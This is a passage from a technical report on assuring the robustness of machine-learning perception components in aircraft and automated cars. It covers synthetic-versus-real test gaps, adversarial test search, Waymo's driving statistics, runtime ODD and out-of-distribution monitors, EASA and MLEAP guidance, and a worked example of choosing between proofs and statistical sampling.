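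Improvements on synthetic images may not carry over to photographs either. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) examines this on SPEED+, a benchmark for estimating a satellite's orientation. The benchmark has synthetic images for training and photographs of a model satellite under two kinds of laboratory lighting, called lightbox and sunlamp. Tuning only the final part of the network reduced the error on synthetic images by 0.10 radians (about 6 degrees) but did not reduce it on the photographs.

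Training one more block of the network had a different effect:

| Images | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 59° | 18° |
| Lightbox | 101° | 67° |
| Sunlamp | 114° | 88° |

This time, 83% of the synthetic gain carried over to the lightbox photographs and 63% to the sunlamp ones. A team with only the synthetic images would have seen both improvements but could not have known that one was worthless in practice. It would also have expected an error of 18 degrees from a network that was wrong by 67 or 88 degrees on real photographs. A synthetic test therefore needs a check against some real images, separately for each condition the ODD permits.

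### Adversarial search

Instead of choosing a condition and recording the result, a tester can look for an input that makes the model fail. In the ISO/IEC draft, adversarial robustness is measurable as the misclassification rate when each input may change by up to a fixed amount. One of the search methods it names is the fast gradient sign method. If $L$ measures the network's error on an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the method computes

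$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\bigr).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel increases the error, and the method changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases it. Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps and returns to the permitted range whenever a step goes outside it.

A search like this can find failures that random noise almost never causes. Suppose that changing any of 10,000 pixels by one grey level shifts a detector's score by 0.01, up or down. Random changes to all the pixels mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 1, while changes that all push it in the same direction move it by 100.

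A failure inside the perturbation set disproves the claim that the output is stable there. But it is little help in estimating how often sensor noise will cause a failure, since noise isn't chosen to exploit the detector's weak points. If the search finds no failure, a better search still might. The draft includes adversarial robustness in robustness within the intended domain, so developers cannot dismiss these failures just because they are artificial. They matter most where someone could tamper with the input.

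For natural conditions, searching the attributes of the ODD is often more useful than searching the pixels. The tester can vary the height of the sun, the visibility and the aircraft's position in a simulator, keep the cases that come closest to failure, and look for worse ones nearby. The search might show that the detector fails to detect the runway when the sun is 4 degrees above the horizon and the surface is wet. Unlike a pattern of altered pixels, these are conditions that a test pilot can look for, and the developers can exclude them from the ODD or collect more training images of them. The developers should add the case to the list of designed tests but leave it out of any estimate of the failure rate, because the search was designed to find failures.

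## Field trials, monitoring and evidence from operation

Designed tests vary only the conditions that somebody thought to include. A field trial also exposes the system to conditions that nobody listed, such as a runway with fresh tyre marks or a road with temporary lanes. If such a condition occurs on 1 landing approach in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 approaches has a 95% chance of including it at least once.

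Someone still has to notice an unfamiliar condition in the recordings. If the runway detector fails, engineers will study the images and may find the cause, but the condition can go unnoticed if the detector succeeds.

### Driving distance and rare failures

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula for a failure-free test, showing at 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and any death would lengthen the test. To estimate the same rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to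 drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve some 96 deaths. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

The argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Strigini points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), posted to a system-safety mailing list. Strictly speaking, a software update in the third year restarts the count.

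Many trials also have a safety driver who takes over when something seems about to go wrong. Developers then have to work out what the car would have done, so the evidence about the most important moments is partly reconstructed.

### Waymo's driving record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Its successor, Waymo, reports over 270 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives the second difference as 55 crashes, so the cars had about 3 rather than the 58 expected from the human benchmark, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

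The distance is almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock asked for, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. At least one crash was fatal. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after being hit by another car. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and with one death in the count the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The figure of 1.09 is also the wrong benchmark, since it covers all American roads. Clubic notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. Injury rates were much easier to compare. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles.

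Waymo built the human benchmark itself, including a 32% correction for injury crashes not reported to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

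*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than all drivers, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. The 90% figure counts against some critics' objection, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), that comparing Waymo with human drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking because the average human's car is old.

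These results apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The comparison excludes freeways, and Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that it hardly ever snows in these areas and that the comparison can't account for time of day. If Waymo added snow to its ODD, the 270 million miles would provide almost no evidence about how safely the cars drive in it. The average reduction is also a poor guide to freeways, because the largest reduction is at intersections, which freeways don't have.

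The average can also hide differences between cities. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. This may well be chance, because the IIHS data end in 2024 and even by March 2026 Waymo had driven only 15.8 million miles there.

### ODD monitors and out-of-distribution detectors

A long record of operation is evidence about the conditions that occurred. A runtime monitor is meant to detect when current conditions fall outside those the evidence covers.

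An ODD monitor compares measured attributes, such as altitude or visibility, with the limits in the specification. It needs a sensor for each attribute, but its rules are simple enough to verify like conventional software. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector compares the input with the training data, for example by checking whether an image is darker than nearly all the training images. This requires no extra sensors, but the detector's limits come from data, and it can be hard to tell which operating conditions they correspond to.

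| Situation | ODD monitor | OOD detector |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens at a permitted altitude | Misses it | May detect it |
| Snow on the runway, with no entry for surface in the ODD | Misses it | May detect it |
| Car leaves Munich, the only permitted city | Detects it by satellite positioning | Probably misses it |
| Forbidden approach angle that is common in the training data | Detects it | Misses it |
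| Ordinary-looking image on which the model fails | Misses it | Misses it |

The fourth case is realistic. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues checked LARD, a public dataset of runway images, against their ODD. Of its 12,212 training images, 7,868 were inside the ODD. A detector trained on the whole set would classify the other 36% as familiar, so they removed those images before training.

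### Safety requirements for the detectors

The Munich example comes from *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The paper argues that a detector needs its own safety requirements because it checks another component and is often a learned component itself. Researchers usually judge such techniques by average scores, such as how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but a good average doesn't show that the detector rejects the inputs it has to reject.

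Their alternative uses sets. Let $A$ be the inputs that the detector accepts, $D$ the inputs that belong to the ODD, and $K$ the inputs on which the network is certain of its answer. The detector has to satisfy

$$A \subseteq D \quad\text{and}\quad A \subseteq K.$$

When the network is certain, its error rate must also be below a set limit. A system that reports "uncertain" when it is uncertain counts as correct. An engineer can check the two conditions on $A$ separately, since neither depends on how $D$ and $K$ overlap.

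Cheng and colleagues suggest judging a network's certainty by whether its answer is correct and what it predicts for slightly altered copies of the input, because the network's own confidence score is sometimes high when the answer is wrong. They expect formal proof to be difficult and propose hypothesis tests instead. The tests need inputs from outside the ODD as well as inside it. A carmaker could collect these by first selling the sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature, which owners would use in varied conditions before the maker upgraded it to automated driving with a narrower ODD.

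The requirement $A \subseteq D$ is too strict for a detector that receives only images. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that such a detector is unlikely to distinguish Munich from another German city, and recommend specifying the domain by visible features such as weather. It seems simpler to keep the geographical limit, add a position check, and apply the requirement to the inputs that both the detector and the position check accept.

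### The DLR flight tests

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests of both kinds of monitor at DLR. The learned component uses a downward-facing camera to detect people on an air taxi's landing site, so that the taxi can abort the landing. In the tests, a six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi and mannequins for the people.

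| Attribute | OD of the aircraft | ODD of the person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |

The team based the ODD limits on the available training data and engineering judgement. Satellite positioning gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth, so the monitor subtracts the terrain height, taken from a stored map, to get height above the ground.

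The out-of-distribution detector computes four numbers for each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (a substitute for contrast) and the share of pixels that lie on edges. It compares them with fixed limits and with their distribution in the training images. A safety switch treats the detections as trustworthy only if neither monitor detects a problem.

The team made 12 flights in October 2022, half of them with settings outside the ODD, such as an altitude of 80 m or a camera tilted by 45°. They then labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 mannequins:

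| | All flights | Images within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of mannequins detected) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The improvement shows that the limits separate easier conditions from harder ones. Its size depends on how far outside the ODD the team chose to fly, and the test doesn't measure how often the monitor would miss an exit from the ODD. Even inside the ODD, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins. Torens and colleagues expect the aircraft to hover and examine the site several times, which helps only if the detector doesn't miss the same person in every frame.

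For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera vertical, so every attribute in the table was within its limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy also looked normal. Only the share of edge pixels showed the blur. It never exceeded 0.01, while on the other images it was at least 0.1.

The team has not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot. In their design, a warning light comes on when the system is discarding images, and the pilot decides what to do. They also ask whether the component may resume once it is back inside its ODD, because an aircraft hovering near 50 m could then switch it on and off repeatedly.

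### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used the same four image measures for their runway detector. Their ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the images came without weather data. They added a third monitor that checked whether the network's internal values resembled those from its correct detections.

On 2,212 synthetic images of unfamiliar runways, the detector made an error on 20.2%, by a strict standard for locating the runway. The percentages below follow from their published results:

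| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors catch almost half of the errors, but they also reject 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would catch about 41% of the errors. Only the monitor of internal values does much better than chance. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

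They also corrupted the images while leaving the recorded position unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect the corruption. The OOD detector rejected every image with medium defocus blur. With medium frosted blur, the runway detector's error rate nearly doubled to 38.6%, yet the OOD detector rejected only 19.4% of the images, about the same share as without corruption. DLR's success with the tape is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of blur. Under severe noise, the monitor of internal values detected only 6% of the errors, while the OOD detector detected them all.

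### The arithmetic of leaving the ODD

A failure rate for the ODD says nothing about operation outside it, and a missed exit can matter more than the model's accuracy. Let $p$ be the failure rate inside the ODD, $q$ the share of operation outside it, $m$ the share of that which the monitor misses, and $f$ the failure rate in the missed cases. If the system handles every detected exit safely, the overall failure rate is

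$$P = (1-q)\,p + q\,m\,f.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.0001, 1% of operation falls outside the ODD, the monitor misses 5% of that, and half of the missed cases fail:

$$P = 0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.000099 + 0.00025 \approx 0.00035$$

About 72% of the failures come from outside the ODD. Making the model ten times as reliable inside the ODD would lower the total to 0.00026. Halving the monitor's miss rate would lower it to 0.00022 and probably be cheaper.

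Validating the monitor also takes fewer samples. If it detects 59 independent exits without missing one, its miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below 0.2% with the same confidence, it has to detect 1,497 without a miss. But the exits have to be typical of those that occur in operation, and test crews may have to fly many of them on purpose, as the DLR team did.

The assumption about detected exits is strong. If the fallback fails in 1% of them, the total rises by 0.000095. False alarms can raise it more. If the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of operation inside the ODD and the same fallback takes over, the total rises by about 0.0005, which is more than the original total.

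### Changing the ODD after deployment

Operating data can show that an ODD limit is in the wrong place, that an attribute is missing, or that conditions occur in different proportions than expected. Developers should act on such findings without waiting for crashes. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how it operates around construction sites, in effect narrowing its ODD. According to *Data*, the federal crash reports contained no incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction.

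Narrowing the ODD after failures can bias the evidence from the same test. Suppose a detector fails on 3 of 30,000 images, visibility is below 6 km in all three, and the developers raise the ODD's minimum visibility to 6 km. They can't count the remaining images as a failure-free test, because they drew the boundary around the failures. They need fresh images, unless they had divided the ODD into cells beforehand and allowed for this in the sample size. A narrower ODD also increases $q$, the share of operation that depends on the monitor.

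To widen the ODD, developers need evidence from conditions in which the component isn't yet allowed to act. They can, for example, run it there without acting on its output, then compare that output with a pilot's answers or with later labels.

People have to review any new ODD limits that software proposes. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) computes a confidence score for a parking system from current conditions and uses decision trees to refine the system's ODD from simulation records. Some rules in the published example overlap, so at 60 km/h in rain of 1 cm per hour, one rule can put the car inside the ODD while another puts it outside. In heavier rain at that speed, the rules accept poor visibility and reject better visibility, which is hard to justify as a safety limit.

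How much of the earlier evidence survives depends on the change:

| Change | Formal proof | Failure-rate estimate | Designed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions occur in new proportions | Still valid | Re-weight or repeat | Still valid |
| Narrower limit | Still valid | Recalculate, with fresh data if failures prompted the change | Keep those inside the new limit |
| Wider limit | Valid only for the old region | Valid only for the old region | Add tests for the new region |
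| New attribute with limits | Valid if the old input set contains all permitted inputs | Recalculate for the permitted values | Recount coverage |
| New camera | Check the input map again | Repeat | Repeat |
| Retrained model | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

The monitors need the same check after retraining. Retraining doesn't change an ODD monitor's rules, but the retrained model may need different limits. An OOD detector needs new thresholds if the training data changed, and a monitor of the model's internal values needs them after any retraining.

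When an ODD limit changes, both the tests and the monitor have to change. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a tool under development that derives both from one model of the ODD, so an engineer would only have to change the limit once.

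## Choosing methods for each requirement

Developers are not entirely free to choose a method, because an authority has to accept the result. But the requirements published so far for learned components mostly state what developers have to show, without specifying whether to use a proof, an estimated failure rate or a set of tests.

### EASA's objectives

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA separates objectives from "anticipated" means of compliance, which are ways an applicant might meet them. These objectives matter most for robustness:

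| Objective | What the applicant has to do | Means that EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04, DM-07 | Set and verify data requirements, including completeness and representativeness | Count data points in cells of the ODD; compare distributions with statistical tests |
| LM-04 | Bound the gap between performance in development and in use | Statistical learning theory, or a large test set |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability over the whole ODD | Test cases with sensor noise and similar changes, including edge and corner cases |
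| LM-13 | Verify the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Test cases, including adversarial inputs and inputs from outside the ODD; formal methods |
| IMP-06 | Verify that conversion for the onboard computer has not harmed the model's properties | Specific methods, such as formal ones |
| IMP-09, IMP-10 | Verify stability and robustness again after conversion | Test cases |

The means of compliance for LM-12 are weaker than the objective. "The whole ODD" includes every permitted condition, but testing covers only the points tried. An applicant with a global proof can meet the objective literally, but one whose system uses camera input cannot and will have to agree with EASA on how many test cases are enough.

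EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13, although limited to local evaluations at present. It is more definite about IMP-06, where it expects methods of this kind to be necessary. If $f$ is the trained model and $h$ the converted version, an applicant might have to prove

$$|h(x) - f(x)| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

where $\tau$ is a tolerance fixed in advance. This property involves two networks at once, and every verifier timed out on the comparable example in the CAISAR tests.

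LM-04 concerns the generalisation gap $G$, the difference between a model's error rate on its training data and its error rate in use. EASA gives a classic bound:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong, and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With a million images, a VC dimension of 100,000 and a risk of 5%, the bound is 0.55, so a detector that made no errors in training could still fail on 55% of the images in use. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. For now, it points applicants to bounds from test data, which do not depend on the model's complexity but need a large test set. A failure-free test gives the simplest bound of this kind.

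EASA also limits how critical a learned component may be. Each item of aviation software or hardware has a development assurance level, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where an error has no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept supervised learning components only if they contain no items at level A or B. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes lower an item's level by adding an independent backup, but EASA does not allow this for learned items. Adding a runtime monitor to a landing system therefore does not make a level B network acceptable, even though it can make the system safer.

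### Rules and standards in preparation

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is now turning it into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply this generic framework to individual aviation domains. In the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, EASA lists regulations on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes among those it intends to amend.

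EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still presented both documents as proposals. It suggested that authorities ask applicants how they verified robustness, but didn't favour any method.

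EASA looks to industry standards for details, particularly the planned process standard ARP6983/ED-324, which a joint SAE and EUROCAE group is developing. Published work on assurance cases already treats the standard's objectives as claims for developers to support with evidence.

ISO/PAS 8800, published by ISO in 2024, is a specification on safety and AI for road vehicles. According to All About Industries' *Creating Trust in AI-Driven Vehicles*, it promotes verification of the component, validation of the system and checks in operation. Developers still have to choose a method for collecting evidence at each of these levels.

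### The MLEAP recommendations

The most detailed advice on methods comes from MLEAP, a two-year research project that EASA commissioned with €1.475 million of EU funding. Its members were Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE, and the software company Numalis. EASA is not bound by the project's conclusions.

The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report*, from May 2024, rates the three families of methods by the property in question:

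| Property | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Not suitable | Suitable | Not suitable |
| Stability of the trained model | Limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in corner cases | Only for specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Together with statistical methods |
| Relevance | Expert judgement | Not suitable | Together with empirical methods |
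| Reachability | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Large input spaces | Needs human effort | By sampling | Locally |

A training algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data change the finished model only slightly. Engineers can study this stability by training the model several times, but the algorithm is probably too large to analyze formally.

The consortium concluded that any meaningful evaluation benefits from combining methods. It found that most provable properties are local, except where a model has few inputs. It would consider relying on empirical methods only for low-criticality applications. It also tested generalisation bounds like those in LM-04 and found them precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.

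The consortium points out that EASA uses "stability" for ordinary inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, while ISO/IEC tends to call both "robustness". A proof about normal sensor noise could therefore support LM-12 under EASA's scheme and a robustness claim under ISO/IEC's.

The rating of statistical methods for corner cases seems high. A sample drawn in proportion to use contains few corner cases, so testers have to sample them deliberately. The consortium recognises this trade-off elsewhere in its report. Numalis sells a formal verification tool and edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series, but the ratings for formal methods are fairly modest.

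A bigger limitation is that the ratings depend only on the property, not on what the ODD states. Slides on MLEAP from a July 2024 event held by EASA (2024) show how much the ODDs differ between the project's own applications. The ODD for the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu consists of the numerical ranges of the original tables, split into smaller ODDs to fit 45 models. The ODD for a network that detects damage on aircraft requires photographs with "acceptable lighting and blur conditions". The ratings list formal methods as suitable for checking stability in both applications, but only the collision avoidance ODD specifies numerical ranges that a verifier can use.

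### A procedure for one requirement

The choice of method is easier when engineers take one requirement at a time and begin with its wording. "The detector shall be robust to haze" could mean three different things:

- The detector always finds the runway in haze.
- It misses the runway on at most 1 in 1,000 hazy approaches.
- It performs no worse in haze than in clear air, within a stated margin.

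A requirement that something must always hold needs a proof, a limit on how often failures may occur needs a failure rate, and a requirement that performance be no worse than under normal conditions needs a comparison. A requirement that gives only a percentage usually needs rewriting. For example, one MLEAP target was to detect 95% of damage on aircraft. If the test photographs show 1,000 dents and 50 lightning strikes, a model that finds every dent but misses every lightning strike scores 95.2% and meets the target. The engineers should either set a separate target for each type of damage or state how often each type occurs in use.

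Next, they check what the ODD contains: names, bounds, dependencies or a distribution. They also check the input map, because tight bounds on visibility are little use to a verifier if nobody can compute what the camera will see. Together, these two checks determine which methods are feasible:

| What the engineers have | Strongest feasible method | What they can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on inputs that are physical quantities | Global proof | The property holds for every input in the ODD |
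| A formula for changes to an input | Local proof | The property holds for all of those changes to the inputs checked |
| A known operational profile | Random sampling from the profile | The overall failure rate is below a limit, with stated confidence |
| Bounds but no profile | Random sampling in each cell | The failure rate in every cell is below a limit, for the distribution sampled there |
| Names of attributes only | Designed tests | The model passed the cases tried |

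The rows do not form a ranking for every requirement. If the requirement is a rate and the profile is known, sampling is a better choice than local proofs, even though a proof is stronger evidence about each image.

Some requirements don't fit any row of the table. For example, no available method can establish that a camera-based detector always finds the runway. The engineers can restate the requirement as a detection rate. They can also require a guarantee from conventional software instead, such as that the aircraft always climbs away if it has no confirmed runway position at 200 ft.

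Whichever method the team chooses, it should record what the method leaves unproved while team members still remember the assumptions. For a proof, the record should include the input set, the assumed sensor errors and the verifier's version. For a failure rate, it should include the source of the profile, the years the profile covers and how the team chose its samples. Anyone who later wants to change the ODD will need this record to decide which evidence is still valid.

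If the evidence doesn't meet the requirement, the remedy depends on the cause. If a counterexample combines conditions that can't occur together, the ODD needs more detail, such as a missing dependency. Real failures confined to one part of the ODD may justify narrowing it. If failures occur throughout, the model has to change. A monitor is useful if it can detect the cause of the failures and the aircraft can operate without the component at that moment.

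Each remedy has a drawback. A new attribute may need a sensor, and a narrower ODD leaves more of the operation to the rest of the system. Changing the model means producing most of the evidence again. EASA warns that going back to the data or the training may also invalidate the test set, so the team may need a new one.

If a verifier runs out of time, the result is inconclusive and does not show that the system fails the requirement. The engineers can split the input set, use a tighter analysis or accept a statistical claim, but they have no reason yet to narrow the ODD.

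### Combining proofs with sampling

Local proofs apply to individual images, but sampling can extend them to a statement about images in use. Suppose engineers draw images independently from the operational profile, and for each one a verifier tries to prove that the runway detector's output stays stable if every pixel changes by up to one grey level. If it succeeds on all $n$ images, they can use the formula for a failure-free test. For a share of 99.9% and 95% confidence,

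$$0.999^{n} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2,$$

so 2,995 images are enough. The engineers can then claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 99.9% of images in use have a neighbourhood in which the same verifier could prove the output stable.

Sampling covers variation in the scene, whose possible appearances cannot all be listed. The proof covers every noise pattern within the limit, including the worst one, so it does not require knowing the noise distribution.

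This claim has several limits. A one-minute approach has 1,800 images, so 0.1% is almost two images per approach. The claim concerns only stability, so someone also has to check that the answer for each sampled image is correct. Changes larger than one grey level, such as thicker haze, are outside the neighbourhoods. The result also depends on the profile, and on the verifier, because a false proof counts as a success.

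A network for camera images is unlikely to pass 2,995 times in a row, but the method still works when only some of the images pass. One of Kaulen's image classifiers, for example, was provably correct and stable on 66.0% of its 10,000 test images. If those images were a random sample from use, the share in use would be at least 65.2% with 95% confidence. That bound is valid, but few safety arguments could rely on a share that low.

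For networks with only a few inputs, proofs can also reduce the amount of sampling needed. Suppose a verifier proves a network correct in cells that account for 95% of use. Failures can then occur only in the other 5%, so a failure rate below 1 in 500 in those cells keeps the overall rate below 1 in 10,000. Showing this takes 1,497 failure-free samples from the unproved cells, compared with 29,956 from the whole ODD.

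The saving depends on how accurate the team's estimate is that the proved cells account for 95% of use. If they account for only 90%, the same samples support an overall limit of 1 in 5,000.

### An aircraft with two learned components

A hypothetical cargo aircraft shows how the choices fit together. It has a collision avoidance network that advises the pilots and a runway detector that checks the position from the conventional landing system. The designers designed the aircraft so that neither component needs assurance level A or B. The detector's ODD covers daylight approaches to 12 airports in visibility of 5 to 50 km.

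The requirement for the collision avoidance network is an "always" statement. The network must never advise a climb when an intruder is 300 to 1,000 ft above, horizontal separation will be lost in 5 to 15 seconds, and the aircraft is climbing or descending at no more than 500 ft/min. These three quantities are the network's only inputs, so a global proof is feasible.

The sensors are not perfect, however. The engineers assume errors of up to 50 ft in relative altitude, 100 ft/min in vertical rate and 1 second in time, so the verifier has to check a larger set:

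| Input | Permitted condition | Range for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | 300 to 1,000 ft | 250 to 1,050 ft |
| Own vertical rate | −500 to 500 ft/min | −600 to 600 ft/min |
| Time until horizontal separation is lost | 5 to 15 s | 4 to 16 s |

Like VerticalCAS, the system has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Suppose the verifier proves the property for eight of them and finds a counterexample for the ninth, which is used after an advisory to climb. In the counterexample, the inputs place the intruder 260 ft above and 16 seconds away. Those values are outside the permitted conditions, but the engineers cannot dismiss them, because sensor error could produce exactly these inputs when the intruder is actually 300 ft above and 15 seconds away.

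The team therefore adds a conventional rule that replaces any advice to climb in this region with "do not climb", so the requirement holds whatever the networks output. They still have to check how the rule affects whole encounters, because a sudden reversal of advice can cause a near collision.

The detector may report a runway position that is wrong by more than 10 m on at most 1 in 1,000 approaches. The airline's landing records provide an operational profile, and nobody has a formula for the camera images, so the engineers choose random sampling of real approaches.

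To show with 95% confidence that a detector fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 approaches, the team needs 2,995 approaches without a failure. A detector that fails on 1 in 5,000 is five times better than required but has only a 55% chance of passing this test. If the team instead plans for 7,760 approaches and allows up to three failures, the same detector has a 93% chance of passing, and the chance of accepting a detector that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 is still 5%.

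With 40 landings a day, the airline would record 2,995 approaches in 75 days. But a summer of recordings would not represent the winter, so the team should record for at least a year and select approaches at random. The team also needs to know the aircraft's true position on each approach. If a learned tool produces these position labels, EASA's conference paper suggests that the tool may itself need qualification, unless somebody fully and independently checks its output.

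Under the third requirement, the detector must find the runway in more than 95% of images when visibility is between 5 and 8 km, and this share may be at most 2 percentage points lower than when visibility is above 20 km. A missed runway is less serious than a false position, because the pilots continue without the extra check.

Synthetic haze would be convenient here, but results on synthetic fog have been a poor guide to results in real fog. The team therefore uses real images, one per approach, with the same mix of airports in both groups. Suppose the detector finds the runway in 98% of 2,000 clear images and 97% of 2,000 hazy ones. The upper 95% confidence limit on the drop is

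$$0.01 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{2000} + \frac{0.97 \times 0.03}{2000}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points, which meets the requirement. With 500 images in each group, the limit would have been 2.6 points, and the same percentages would not have been enough.

| Requirement | Evidence | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Never advise a climb towards the intruder | Global proof for eight networks, and a conventional rule around all nine | Safety of whole encounters; larger sensor errors |
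| False position on at most 1 in 1,000 approaches | Failure count on random approaches | Performance at other airports or with a different mix of weather |
| At most 2 points worse in haze | Comparison of real images | Performance in the thickest permitted haze, if most test images are near 8 km |

### Adding night operation

A year later, the airline wants to land at night. The proof for the collision avoidance networks is still valid, because light is not one of their inputs and the ranges of those inputs have not changed. It would need to be rechecked if a camera tracked the intruder. A proof about whole encounters would also need to be rechecked if pilots respond more slowly at night.

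None of the evidence for the detector applies to night images, in which a runway is mainly a pattern of lights. How much of the daytime evidence remains valid depends on how the developers add night operation. They can retrain the detector on day and night images together, or they can keep it for the day and train a separate network for the night. With two networks, conventional software can choose between them using the height of the sun, which it calculates from the date, time and position.

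| Evidence | One retrained detector | Separate night network |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for the collision avoidance networks | Keep | Keep |
| False positions by day | Repeat with fresh approaches | Keep |
| False positions by night | New test | New test |
| Haze comparison by day | Repeat | Keep |
| Haze comparison by night, against clear nights | New test | New test |
| Designed tests | Repeat, and add night cases | Keep, and add night cases |
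| Monitor of image brightness | New thresholds | Keep the day thresholds and add a set for the night |
| Software that selects the network | Not needed | Verify, with extra tests at twilight |

A separate network saves the team at least 2,995 daytime approaches, but the aircraft has to carry two networks and the team has to maintain both. If both networks meet the limit on false positions, the overall rate meets it too, however many flights the airline moves to night.

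The haze comparison needs a new baseline of clear nights, because comparing hazy nights with clear days would mix the effects of haze and darkness. The team also has to set a minimum level of performance for clear nights.

### Comparison with published pipelines

The MLEAP consortium organises its recommendations as a six-step pipeline. Developers assess the data, design the model, then train and evaluate it with empirical and statistical methods. If the model misses its targets, they go back to the data. After implementing the model, they test it in the target environment and may return to the design if performance drops substantially. If system requirements change after deployment, they rerun the earlier checks.

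This pipeline follows the order of development, so it shows when each check is due more clearly than the requirement-by-requirement procedure does. It is less helpful for deciding which evidence remains valid after a change. In the night example, rerunning everything would require another year of daytime recordings for an unchanged network. Rerunning is still a sensible default when it is quick. Nine queries on small networks may take only seconds, and repeating them would reveal whether someone had changed a network without recording it.

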